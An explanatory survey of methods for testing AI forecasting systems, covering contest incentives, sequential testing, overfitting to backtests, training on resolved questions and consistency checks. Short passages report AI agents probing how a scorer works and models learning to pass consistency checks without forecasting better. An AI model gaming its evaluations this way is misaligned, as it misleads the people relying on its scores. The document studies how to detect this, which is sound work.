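Contests can reward distortion even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions about numbers, in which a forecaster that knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported those probabilities honestly, 16.2% when it distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when it distorted two.

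They also simulated 10,000 contests of ten yes/no questions. The forecasters most likely to reach the top five were skilled ones who randomly changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly were the least likely to reach the top five, behind even the unskilled ones, whose larger errors were sometimes lucky.

Forecasters have less incentive to distort their forecasts when there are more questions. In the first simulation, distorting one forecast gained much less once there were about ten questions. But the number of competitors also matters. In a contest with 100 forecasters and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for some less accurate rivals.

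Real contestants have done this deliberately. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models use such strategies, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. But a contest can reward a system's overconfidence even if the system has no strategy. If a developer enters several systems that make different bold assumptions and keeps the winner, it may be a system whose assumptions happened to be right that time.

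Some scoring rules distort forecasts however many questions there are. If a contest averages the Brier score over only the questions a forecaster chooses to answer, someone with an average of 0.16 does better by skipping every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, because even forecasting their true probabilities gives an expected score worse than 0.16. Entering the reference forecast for skipped questions, as in the 100-question test, removes the benefit of skipping.

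Sempere and Lawsen found a larger distortion on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform that averaged each forecaster's daily scores over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score, but if it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. The platform could avoid this by always dividing the sum of the daily scores by the full year, even when a question resolves early.

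### Contest rules that reward honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine a contest's winner, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. In their example, one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and another believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so they believe they have a 20% chance of winning. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%.

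Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score).

The forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it can improve this chance only by lowering its own expected Brier score, which honest reporting minimises. In the example, the forecaster that believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80%, but only 49.4% by reporting 95%. With several events, the organiser averages these chances across them. The rule rewards honesty even if the events are correlated.

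The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. In a second version, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if the forecasters believe that learning about one event would tell them nothing about the others, which isn't true of questions that depend on the same election.

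The second version also needs many questions. Suppose two systems differ by 0.010. The better one wins each lottery 50.5% of the time, so it needs about 7,100 questions for an 80% chance of winning overall. If the organiser compared average scores instead, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.065, about 30 questions would be enough.

Sempere and Lawsen point out that a lottery also can't remove the incentive if the ranking itself is valuable. A company that advertises its first place in a tournament may care more about the ranking than the prize money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, which such a company would probably dislike. A harness can avoid much of the problem by testing a stated claim on several periods and giving no special importance to first place.

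### Checking the results every day

If a tester checks a live test every day and stops once the system has a significant lead, the chance of a false alarm rises above the 5% that an ordinary significance test allows. That 5% applies to a single check at a time chosen in advance. Each extra check adds another chance of one, and a tester who kept checking forever would eventually get a significant result even if the systems were equally good.

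In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated 600 pairs of forecasts from two equally good forecasters. When the tester could stop early, after 150, 300 or 450 outcomes, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate gave a false alarm 12% of the time. The usual tests of calibration have the same problem. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) note in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that these tests are valid only if the tester fixes the evaluation period beforehand.

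Both papers replace the usual test with one based on e-values, which can be understood as the results of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the reference is at least as good as the system. The odds are set so that, if this claim is true, the tester can't expect to make money. The chance of ever turning the $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every outcome, stop on reaching $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim.

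Suppose the reference gives each event 30% and the system gives it 70%. The system has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is above 50%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel's method lets the tester place a bet that multiplies the money by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't. At a true probability of 50% the bet is fair, because (1.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1. If 7 of the first 10 events happen, the $1 becomes 1.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ $1.83. If 35 of the first 50 happen, it becomes about $20.80, and the tester can stop and reject the claim.

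The tester can choose larger or smaller bets, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the outcome being bet on. The bets in the example assume that the true probability is 60%, three-quarters of the way from the reference's forecast to the system's. A poor choice makes the money grow more slowly but doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm.

A method that allows this freedom to stop needs more evidence than an ordinary test. In the 100-question example, the system that scored 0.145 led by 0.065, with an ordinary 95% margin of about ±0.055, so the interval excludes zero. Betting on the same 100 questions with the same three-quarters rule would turn $1 into only about $12, so the tester would have to continue.

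Henzi and Ziegel test the claim that the reference is at least as good on every forecast. Rejecting it shows only that the system was better some of the time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test which forecaster is better on average, which is usually what a tester needs to know. They also provide a confidence sequence, an interval that the tester recalculates after each outcome. There is a 95% probability that every one of these intervals contains the true average difference up to the time it was calculated, however often the tester checks.

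They used it to compare FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were better on average, but the interval showed this clearly only after about 10,000 games. The main method requires a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, so a tester who prefers the logarithmic score has to restrict the forecasts to a fixed range or use one of their other methods.

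*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends these methods to many forecasters at once, with examples from Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts. The tester keeps a list of the forecasters that could still be the best instead of naming a single winner.

A tester can't treat forecasts as a simple series of bets if the system makes new ones before earlier ones resolve. This happens, for example, when a system forecasts each day what will happen 30 days later. Henzi and Ziegel divide such forecasts into 30 series, so that each forecast is made after the previous one in its series has resolved. They multiply the results within each series and average across the series, which makes the test weaker. For the same reason, a tester can't count 100 forecasts about one election as 100 successive bets if the system made them all before the vote.

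## What happens when developers tune or train a system against the test?

Developers usually run a backtest more than once. They change the prompt, run the same questions again and keep the change if the score improves. Even if nobody cheats, each change they keep fits the system a little more closely to those questions, so its score on them becomes a worse guide to how well it will forecast others.

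### The best of 100 equal versions

The winner's curse applies when a developer picks the best of its own versions, as it does when rival systems compete in a contest. If a developer tries 100 equally good versions, the luckiest will typically look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. FutureSearch reports a margin of ±0.003 on its backtest BTF-3, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.0015, so the luckiest version would look about 0.0038 better on the Brier scale than it is.

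| Equally good versions tried | Winner's typical luck, in standard errors | In Brier points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0049 |

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. When versions give nearly the same forecasts, their errors are correlated, and the gain from luck is smaller. Still, 0.0038 is more than seven times the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on that benchmark. On a test with only 100 questions, the same search would typically gain about 0.016 by luck, which is most of the 0.02 margin in the 100-question example.

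Tuning can also produce real improvements. If the versions differ as much in true quality as in luck, the best scorer among 100 will lead the average by about 0.0053, and about half of that lead will be real. The developer can measure the real part only on fresh questions, not on the ones used to choose the winner.

### Building on earlier scores

The inflation can be much larger when a developer uses earlier scores to design the next version, a practice statisticians call adaptive reuse. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an extreme case in a competition with yes/no answers. A contestant who knows nothing submits hundreds of random answer lists and sees each list's score. About half score above 50% by luck. The contestant then combines those higher-scoring lists by taking the majority answer to each question, and submits the result.

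If 400 lists of random answers are scored on 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the best single list will be right about 52% of the time. A majority vote of the lists that scored above 50% will be right about 57% of the time, because it adds up many slight agreements with the true answers, but it will be right only half the time on new questions. A developer who tries 400 prompts, keeps those that scored above average and averages their forecasts does something similar in good faith, though averaging often improves forecasts for legitimate reasons.

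An ordinary analysis can go wrong in the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin flip. An imaginary analyst reserved half of the items for checking, as a holdout. She looked for measurements that correlated with the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest. On the holdout, this combination appeared to predict the label more than 63% of the time, but its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout result was too high because she had already used the holdout to choose the measurements.

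Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits its test set to limit the effect of tuning against it. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the competition, while the final ranking depends on the other part. The split protects the final ranking, but contestants can still inflate the visible scores by tuning to them.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout that lets a developer consult a holdout many times while revealing very little about it. The developer can use the training questions freely but can reach the holdout only through a program:

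1. The developer submits a version of the system. The program computes its average score on the training questions and on the holdout.
2. The program compares the difference between these averages with a threshold, such as 0.01, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training average, so the developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
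4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout average plus some noise, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Suppose a version has a Brier score of 0.140 on the training questions and 0.146 on the holdout. The developer sees 0.140. A change then improves the training score to 0.130 but worsens the holdout score to 0.150. The developer sees about 0.151 and knows that the change fitted only the training questions.

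Because of the noise, no single holdout question has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy, so the developer can't use the answers to fit the system to individual questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the system's true average score until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

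Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy in a repeat of the coin-flip experiment. In another experiment, where 20 of the measurements did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

But the proven guarantee is too weak for a forecasting benchmark. For 100 queries, a budget of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 350 million questions to keep every answer within 0.02 of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they added far less noise in their own experiments. The guarantee also assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from one population, while forecasting questions depend on shared events and change with the news.

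Their paper also describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and suits a pass rule better. Suppose each version of an unskilled system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, and the tester tells the developer only whether it passed. Until the first pass, the developer hears only "fail", which gives no clue about how to fit the next version to the questions, so the chance of a lucky pass within 20 attempts is at most 2%. If the tester published an exact score each time, the developer could use the scores the way the contestant with the random lists did. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly recommends that scientists explore one set of data freely and use the holdout only to confirm hypotheses before publication.

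### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is meant for public leaderboards. It reports a new score only when a contestant improves by a set step:

1. The organiser chooses a step, such as 0.01.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its score on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the contestant's previous best by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
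4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best score.

If the previous best is 0.15, a submission that scores 0.145 leaves the leaderboard at 0.15, while one that scores 0.137 changes it to 0.14. The contestant with the random lists now learns almost nothing, because very few of those lists beat the previous best by a full step.

With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder limits the error in the best score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the error from the attack by 10 but the Ladder's limit by only about 1.1. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). This is lower than the Ladder's limit, so a better method may exist.

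The guarantee covers only the best score so far. This restriction makes the guarantee possible, because under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions if each may depend on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the differences between the two submissions on each item. When they ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary leaderboard. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from their simulation of the attack.

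For forecasting, the Ladder has much the same weakness as Thresholdout. With 100 submissions on BTF-3's 1,907 questions, its formula guarantees only that the best score is within about 0.26 of its true value, which is more than the 0.25 Brier score of a constant 50% forecast. The method may work much better in practice, but a step of 0.01 would still have hidden the 0.009 improvement FutureSearch found when it moved GPT-5.5 to different software.

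A contestant can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In a backtest, hiding the scores achieves little if the developer can look up the outcomes, which are already public.

Blum and Hardt suggest that their result may explain why heavy reuse of a test set sometimes does little damage. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last is effectively following the Ladder.

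### Backtests in finance

Traders met this problem early because they can try thousands of strategies on the same price history. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and colleagues developed two widely known corrections for the effect of trying many strategies.

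The deflated Sharpe ratio, from 2014, compares the best strategy's Sharpe ratio with the highest one that luck alone would typically produce from the same number of attempts. It also accounts for the length of the record and the frequency of extreme returns. The same idea applies to Brier scores. If the best of 100 versions beats their average score by 0.005, and that lead is more than three standard errors, luck alone would still typically account for 0.0038 of it.

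This correction depends on an accurate count of the attempts, including those that the developer abandoned. The other correction, the probability of backtest overfitting, asks how well choosing the best past performer works:

1. The analyst divides the history into equal periods, for example 16.
2. The analyst chooses eight periods, finds the strategy that did best in them, and looks up its rank in the other eight.
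3. The analyst repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight periods.
4. The probability of overfitting is the share of these trials in which the winner ranked in the bottom half.

If no strategy has any skill, this happens about half the time. A developer of forecasting systems could do the same with questions from 16 periods and the saved scores of every version. A low probability would show that choosing by score tends to find better versions, but it would not rule out leaks in the questions, because a leak would help the same version in every period.

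### Searching for a signal where there is none

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, proposes a "falsification audit" that can also detect leaks and programming errors. The analyst runs the whole search, from preparing the data to choosing and trading the winner, on artificial prices that contain no usable signal. Any success must then come from luck or from a fault in the procedure. The audit uses five kinds of artificial data:

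| Artificial data | Fault that it should expose |
|---|---|
| Independent random returns | Choosing the luckiest of many strategies |
| Random returns that switch between calm and turbulent periods | Using later data to adjust for volatility |
| Prices that bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes | Trading at prices that nobody could have obtained |
| Returns driven by the market as a whole | Mistaking exposure to the market for skill |
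| Random returns whose large movements cluster | Underestimating uncertainty |

The prices in the third row contain a pattern that nobody could profit from. A procedure fails the audit if, on any of the five kinds of data, it does suspiciously well after the period it used to choose its strategy. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each kind has a threshold that a sound procedure would exceed 1% of the time. If a procedure passes, the analyst runs it on real prices and measures how far the winning strategy's result falls from the selection period to later data.

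As written, the rule computes the thresholds from the tested procedure's own runs, so a procedure that always looked ahead would raise its own threshold. In his simulations, Nikolopoulos instead took the thresholds from a harmless random strategy, which avoids this problem.

He first measured how well a search can do by luck on independent random returns. The table shows the average size of the winner's test statistic. A statistic above 1.96 counts as significant.

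| Strategies tried | Winner in the selection period | Same strategy on later data | Winners that looked significant when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The figure for 100 strategies is above 2.5 because the search also counted strategies that lost unusually large amounts. On later data, the winners did no better than a single strategy chosen without any search, which would average about 0.80.

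Trying similar strategies is less likely to produce a good result by luck than trying the same number of different ones, but it is hard to count how many independent attempts they amount to. In one experiment, 400 settings of the same machine-learning model were so alike that, by a standard measure, they amounted to only about three independent attempts. The best of them still looked significant 88% of the time. A correction based on three attempts would be much too small, because such a model can fit chance patterns in its data even when its settings barely differ.

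Nikolopoulos also audited procedures with known faults. One that had access to future returns failed the audit every time on every kind of data in that experiment. A strategy that bet on price reversals looked harmless on most of the data but failed every time on the bouncing prices. The best of 100 random strategies had significant results over 99% of the time in the selection period, but only 5% to 6% of the time on later data.

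The audit can miss real signals. In simulations, it always detected a planted signal that was strong and often active, but it detected a weak, rarely active one only 4.8% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm.

According to the paper's abstract, its case studies confirm that many apparent findings are artefacts, but only one of the three clearly revealed an artefact. In the first, a deep-learning model for an American share fund traded more in turbulent periods on both real and artificial data, but did not predict returns on either. In the second, a strategy's profits remained significant after Nikolopoulos allowed for well-known market factors. In the third, testing with shuffled dates gave almost the same result as testing in order. The cases illustrate how the audit works, but they don't establish how common artefacts are.

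A tester could adapt the audit for forecasting by replacing the real outcomes with random ones drawn at the base rate and running the developer's whole search on them. If the winning version then beat the base rate on a new set of random outcomes, the procedure would have to have a fault. This test wouldn't catch a model that remembers real outcomes, because remembering them doesn't help it predict random ones.

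Developers can also tune a system until it passes the audit. Nikolopoulos therefore suggests publishing some versions of the artificial data for practice and keeping others private for the final check.

### Training on resolved questions

A developer can also train the model itself on past outcomes. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the higher rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to a small open-weight model as follows:

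1. The model receives a resolved Polymarket question, along with news headlines from before a chosen date.
2. It writes out its reasoning and gives a probability, several times over.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of minus its Brier score.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely.

Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, answering 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the answers earn −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04, so training favours the reasoning behind the last two. A single outcome can't show that 80% was a better forecast than 60%. But over thousands of questions, honest probabilities earn the best average reward because the Brier score is proper.

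The training method can undo a scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. A common algorithm called GRPO divides the differences in reward between a model's attempts at each question by their standard deviation. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a question, forecasting 95% and 99%. Under the Brier score, the 99% forecast earns 0.0024 more than the other if the event happens and 0.0776 less if it doesn't, so it has the higher expected reward only if the true probability is above 97%. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size, so the 99% forecast is favored whenever the true probability is above 50%.

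Turtel and colleagues observed this overconfidence. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, only 8% were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. They reduced both problems by taking away reward for such text.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds to the Brier score a bonus for correct answers on questions where the model has to name an answer itself. With the Brier score alone, a model that gives its answer to a hard question a low probability earns little extra for being right, so it may stop looking for good answers. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so reporting an honest probability is still the best strategy. On a validation set, the bonus improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

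### Early outcomes that give away later ones

Training on past events creates a leak that ordinary machine learning doesn't have. If a model learns who won an election before it has to predict who won the earlier primaries, the election result gives away much of the answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that such training teaches the model to recall events rather than forecast them.

Ordering the questions by date prevents this, but the model then practises forecasting only a short way ahead. By the time it reaches a question about June, it has already learned what happened in May, so it never learns to forecast June from the previous January.

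Turtel and colleagues used each question once, in date order. They report that repeating the questions leads to severe overfitting, because the model has already "learned" the future.

These leaks happen during training, so they don't contaminate a later test if the forecast dates and outcomes of all its questions fall after the training data. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), the training questions resolved by 15 December 2024 and the test questions resolved on or after 25 December. A question that resolved on 25 December could have a forecast date in early December, when some of the training outcomes were still in the future. Turtel and colleagues avoided this overlap by setting every forecast date in the test after the last training outcome.

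### Results on later questions

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, after removing those whose headlines appeared to contain later information. The final version had trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 software-generated ones, and it combined the forecasts from seven runs.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
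| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| Model after training | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price at the same time | 0.151 |

Training improved the score by 0.025, far more than luck would explain. The 0.011 lead over o1 is less secure. The team compared several training methods on the same 1,265 questions and scaled up the one that did best, so the final score probably includes some luck from that choice.

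Part of the improvement may also come from newer information, since the trained model had learned the outcomes of many recent events that the original had not. A second test several months later would show how much of the gain remains once that information is old.

Training may also have mainly corrected the model's overconfidence, which a simple statistical adjustment can do without retraining. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing training with such an adjustment, using the same data, model and computing budget. It also advises testing trained forecasters on questions that were still open during training.

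More recent work separates training and test data more strictly. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used only questions whose forecast dates and outcomes came after the base model's release, and hid market prices during training so that the model couldn't copy them. All 265 test questions resolved after the 2,113 training questions. Even if two versions' scores differ as little from question to question as those of the strong systems on BTF-3, a test of that size can't reliably detect a score difference smaller than about 0.011.

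In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), training ended by 25 August 2026, and the test used only Polymarket questions that opened on or after 31 August. None of these markets had opened when training ended, so the test questions could not have appeared in the training data.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on live questions. Its software writes about 2,000 questions a day and stores the model's forecasts. Once an event's outcome is known, it calculates the reward and updates the model. The developers report that the model's predictions improved over time. To rule out easier questions as the cause, a tester would need to have a copy of the model without this training forecast the same questions each day.

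### When the score becomes the target

Tuning and training can both run into Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A Brier score is a reasonable sign of forecasting ability in a system that nobody has fitted to the test. Once developers select for the score, they also select for anything else that improves it, such as luck, a leak or a quirk in the scoring.

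A capable system may look for such quirks itself. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents in one evaluation had acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A locked plan doesn't prevent overfitting, because the developer may have tuned the system on the same questions before locking the plan. Systems can also be overfitted to consistency checks.

FutureSearch guards against overfitting by using outside live contests as its final test, where it can't grade its own work. The company doesn't say how many versions it tried on BTF-3. If its system was the highest-scoring of 100 equally good versions, luck would account for about 0.004 of its 0.010 lead over the strongest single-model agent there, and the rest would be real.

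A live contest removes this luck because the developer didn't use its questions to choose the version. But reliably detecting a true lead of 0.006 takes about 920 independent questions, or roughly three seasons of Metaculus's main tournament. The developer would also have to enter the same version each time and say beforehand which contests will count.

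## How can reasoning be tested when the outcome is far off or never comes?

A good score in a live contest is evidence that a system forecasts well a few months ahead, but it doesn't show that the system's reasoning was sound. A system can correctly predict that a government will fall in June and give a reason that turns out to be false. Many of the forecasts people most want are also hard to score, such as those about the year 2050, about what would follow if a law passed, or about whether the law would be the cause.

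Backtesting doesn't work for long-range questions. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* points out that a ten-year forecast with a known outcome must have an as-of date ten years ago, and every current model has learned about those ten years in training. Testers have therefore looked for faults they can detect before the outcome is known, and for nearer outcomes that can stand in for distant ones.

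### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Forecasts can contradict one another, and a tester can detect this without knowing any outcomes. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. The two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%. If the system bets at its own odds, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins and the same for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens, making a certain profit of $0.20. If the probabilities added up to 80%, that person would profit by buying both tickets from the system instead.

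A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make one against a set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts all fit a single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes.

If the odds never moved, the bettor could repeat the trade forever, so the profit would not measure how bad the inconsistency was. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solve this by treating the system as a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. On each question, the bettor earns ln(new probability/old probability), using the probabilities of the outcome that occurred. In the example, the bettor moves both prices from 60% to 50%. If the candidate wins, the bettor loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the first question. The correct answer to the second is "no", whose probability has risen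 from 40% to 50%, so the bettor gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The total profit is 0.041, and it is the same if the candidate loses.

This measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite give a profit of 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both sums miss 100% by ten points. In the second pair, one forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the other implies 1%, which is a much larger disagreement.

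### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 written from news articles, all resolved in mid-2024. Software turned them into sets of logically related questions. About a dozen forecasters, each combining a prompt with a language model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question separately. The table shows how strongly the bettor's profit correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores for six of the ten checks. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

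| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
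| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The highest of ten correlations is partly luck, but the conditional check did well on both sets of questions. The combined figure for the news questions is less certain, because with only 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.8.

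General ability may also explain some of the link, since a stronger model tends to be better at both logic and forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets. The conditional check correlated more strongly than MMLU on both sets, but the negation check correlated only slightly more strongly on one and in the wrong direction on the other.

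Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested later models more thoroughly in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by combining bets on the answers. One model gave 40% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 81.67% to either. A bettor could buy the first two for 78.33 cents, sell the third for 81.67 cents, and keep the difference.

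The ranking by guaranteed profit was close to the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit but only 32 in Brier score.

However, consistency depends heavily on the prompt. Adding irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold, and adding a real news headline about the company also increased it. A tester comparing two systems must therefore give both the same wording. Andrews and Sarkar also stress that consistency is not accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

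### Patching the forecasts

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program generates a related one, gets the underlying model's forecasts for both, and calculates how a bettor would correct them. It returns the corrected forecast for the original question. For example, if the model gives 70% to one wording and 40% to another, the program returns about 55%.

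They applied the program to GPT-4o-mini with three of the checks. The program made the model more consistent on the checks it was correcting, and repeating the correction helped further. But the program did not reliably make the model more consistent on other checks or improve the model's Brier score.

The bettor's profit is an improvement in the logarithmic score that holds whatever happens, but the guarantee covers the two answers together, and the program reports only one. If the event happens, moving the 40% answer to 55% improves the score more than moving the 70% answer to 55% worsens it, but a user who asked only the question with the 70% answer gets a worse forecast.

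A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly by always answering 50%. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better, and suggest having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several experiments in which training made models more consistent, so developers could well start training models to pass these checks.

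*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a more successful correction. A forecasting agent answers related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and the method uses the agent's reasoning on each to reconcile the answers. This improved consistency and accuracy. The reasoning may reveal which answer rests on a mistake, whereas ArbitrageForecaster uses only the numbers and has to compromise between them.

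### Forecasts that are possible but absurd

According to FutureSearch, leading forecasting agents now rarely break the laws of probability, so the company looks for forecasts that obey those laws but have implausible implications. Suppose an agent gives 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% to Russia invading Austria. These forecasts pass the consequence check, but together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an 87.5% chance that Austria is among those it invades. A sensible correction would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot.

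FutureSearch had a language model review the forecasts of nine agents on BTF-3, its backtest, and correct such absurdities. It measured inconsistency by how far the review moved the forecasts. The change per question ranged from 0.96 percentage points for the most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, to 2.04 points for the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5. These were also the most and least accurate agents, respectively. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

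The corrected forecasts had better Brier scores for every agent. Four of the improvements were statistically significant, at 0.0017 to 0.0031. The less consistent agents tended to gain more.

These results support using the review to improve forecasts, but they don't show that it measures only consistency. The reviewer needs knowledge of European politics as well as logic to decide that Austria is an unlikely target. An agent may need few corrections because it shares the reviewer's opinions, including any that are wrong. The gains in accuracy suggest that the reviewer's opinions were mostly good on these questions, which resolved within weeks or months.

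FutureSearch argues that consistency checks work equally well for questions 30 years away, because they need no outcomes. The calculation does work at that range, but nobody has shown that consistency is still linked to accuracy so far ahead. A forecaster can have a plausible and consistent view of 2050 that is wrong throughout. FutureSearch wouldn't rely on any single number for forecasts that distant, though it considers consistency the best signal available. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so the link can eventually be tested over a few years.

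### Predicting the results of repeated experiments

Repeated scientific studies provide outcomes that nobody has to wait for. When researchers repeat a published study, the new result may stay private for months, and testers can ask systems to predict it before it is released. The system has to judge whether a claim is sound, and it can't find the answer online.

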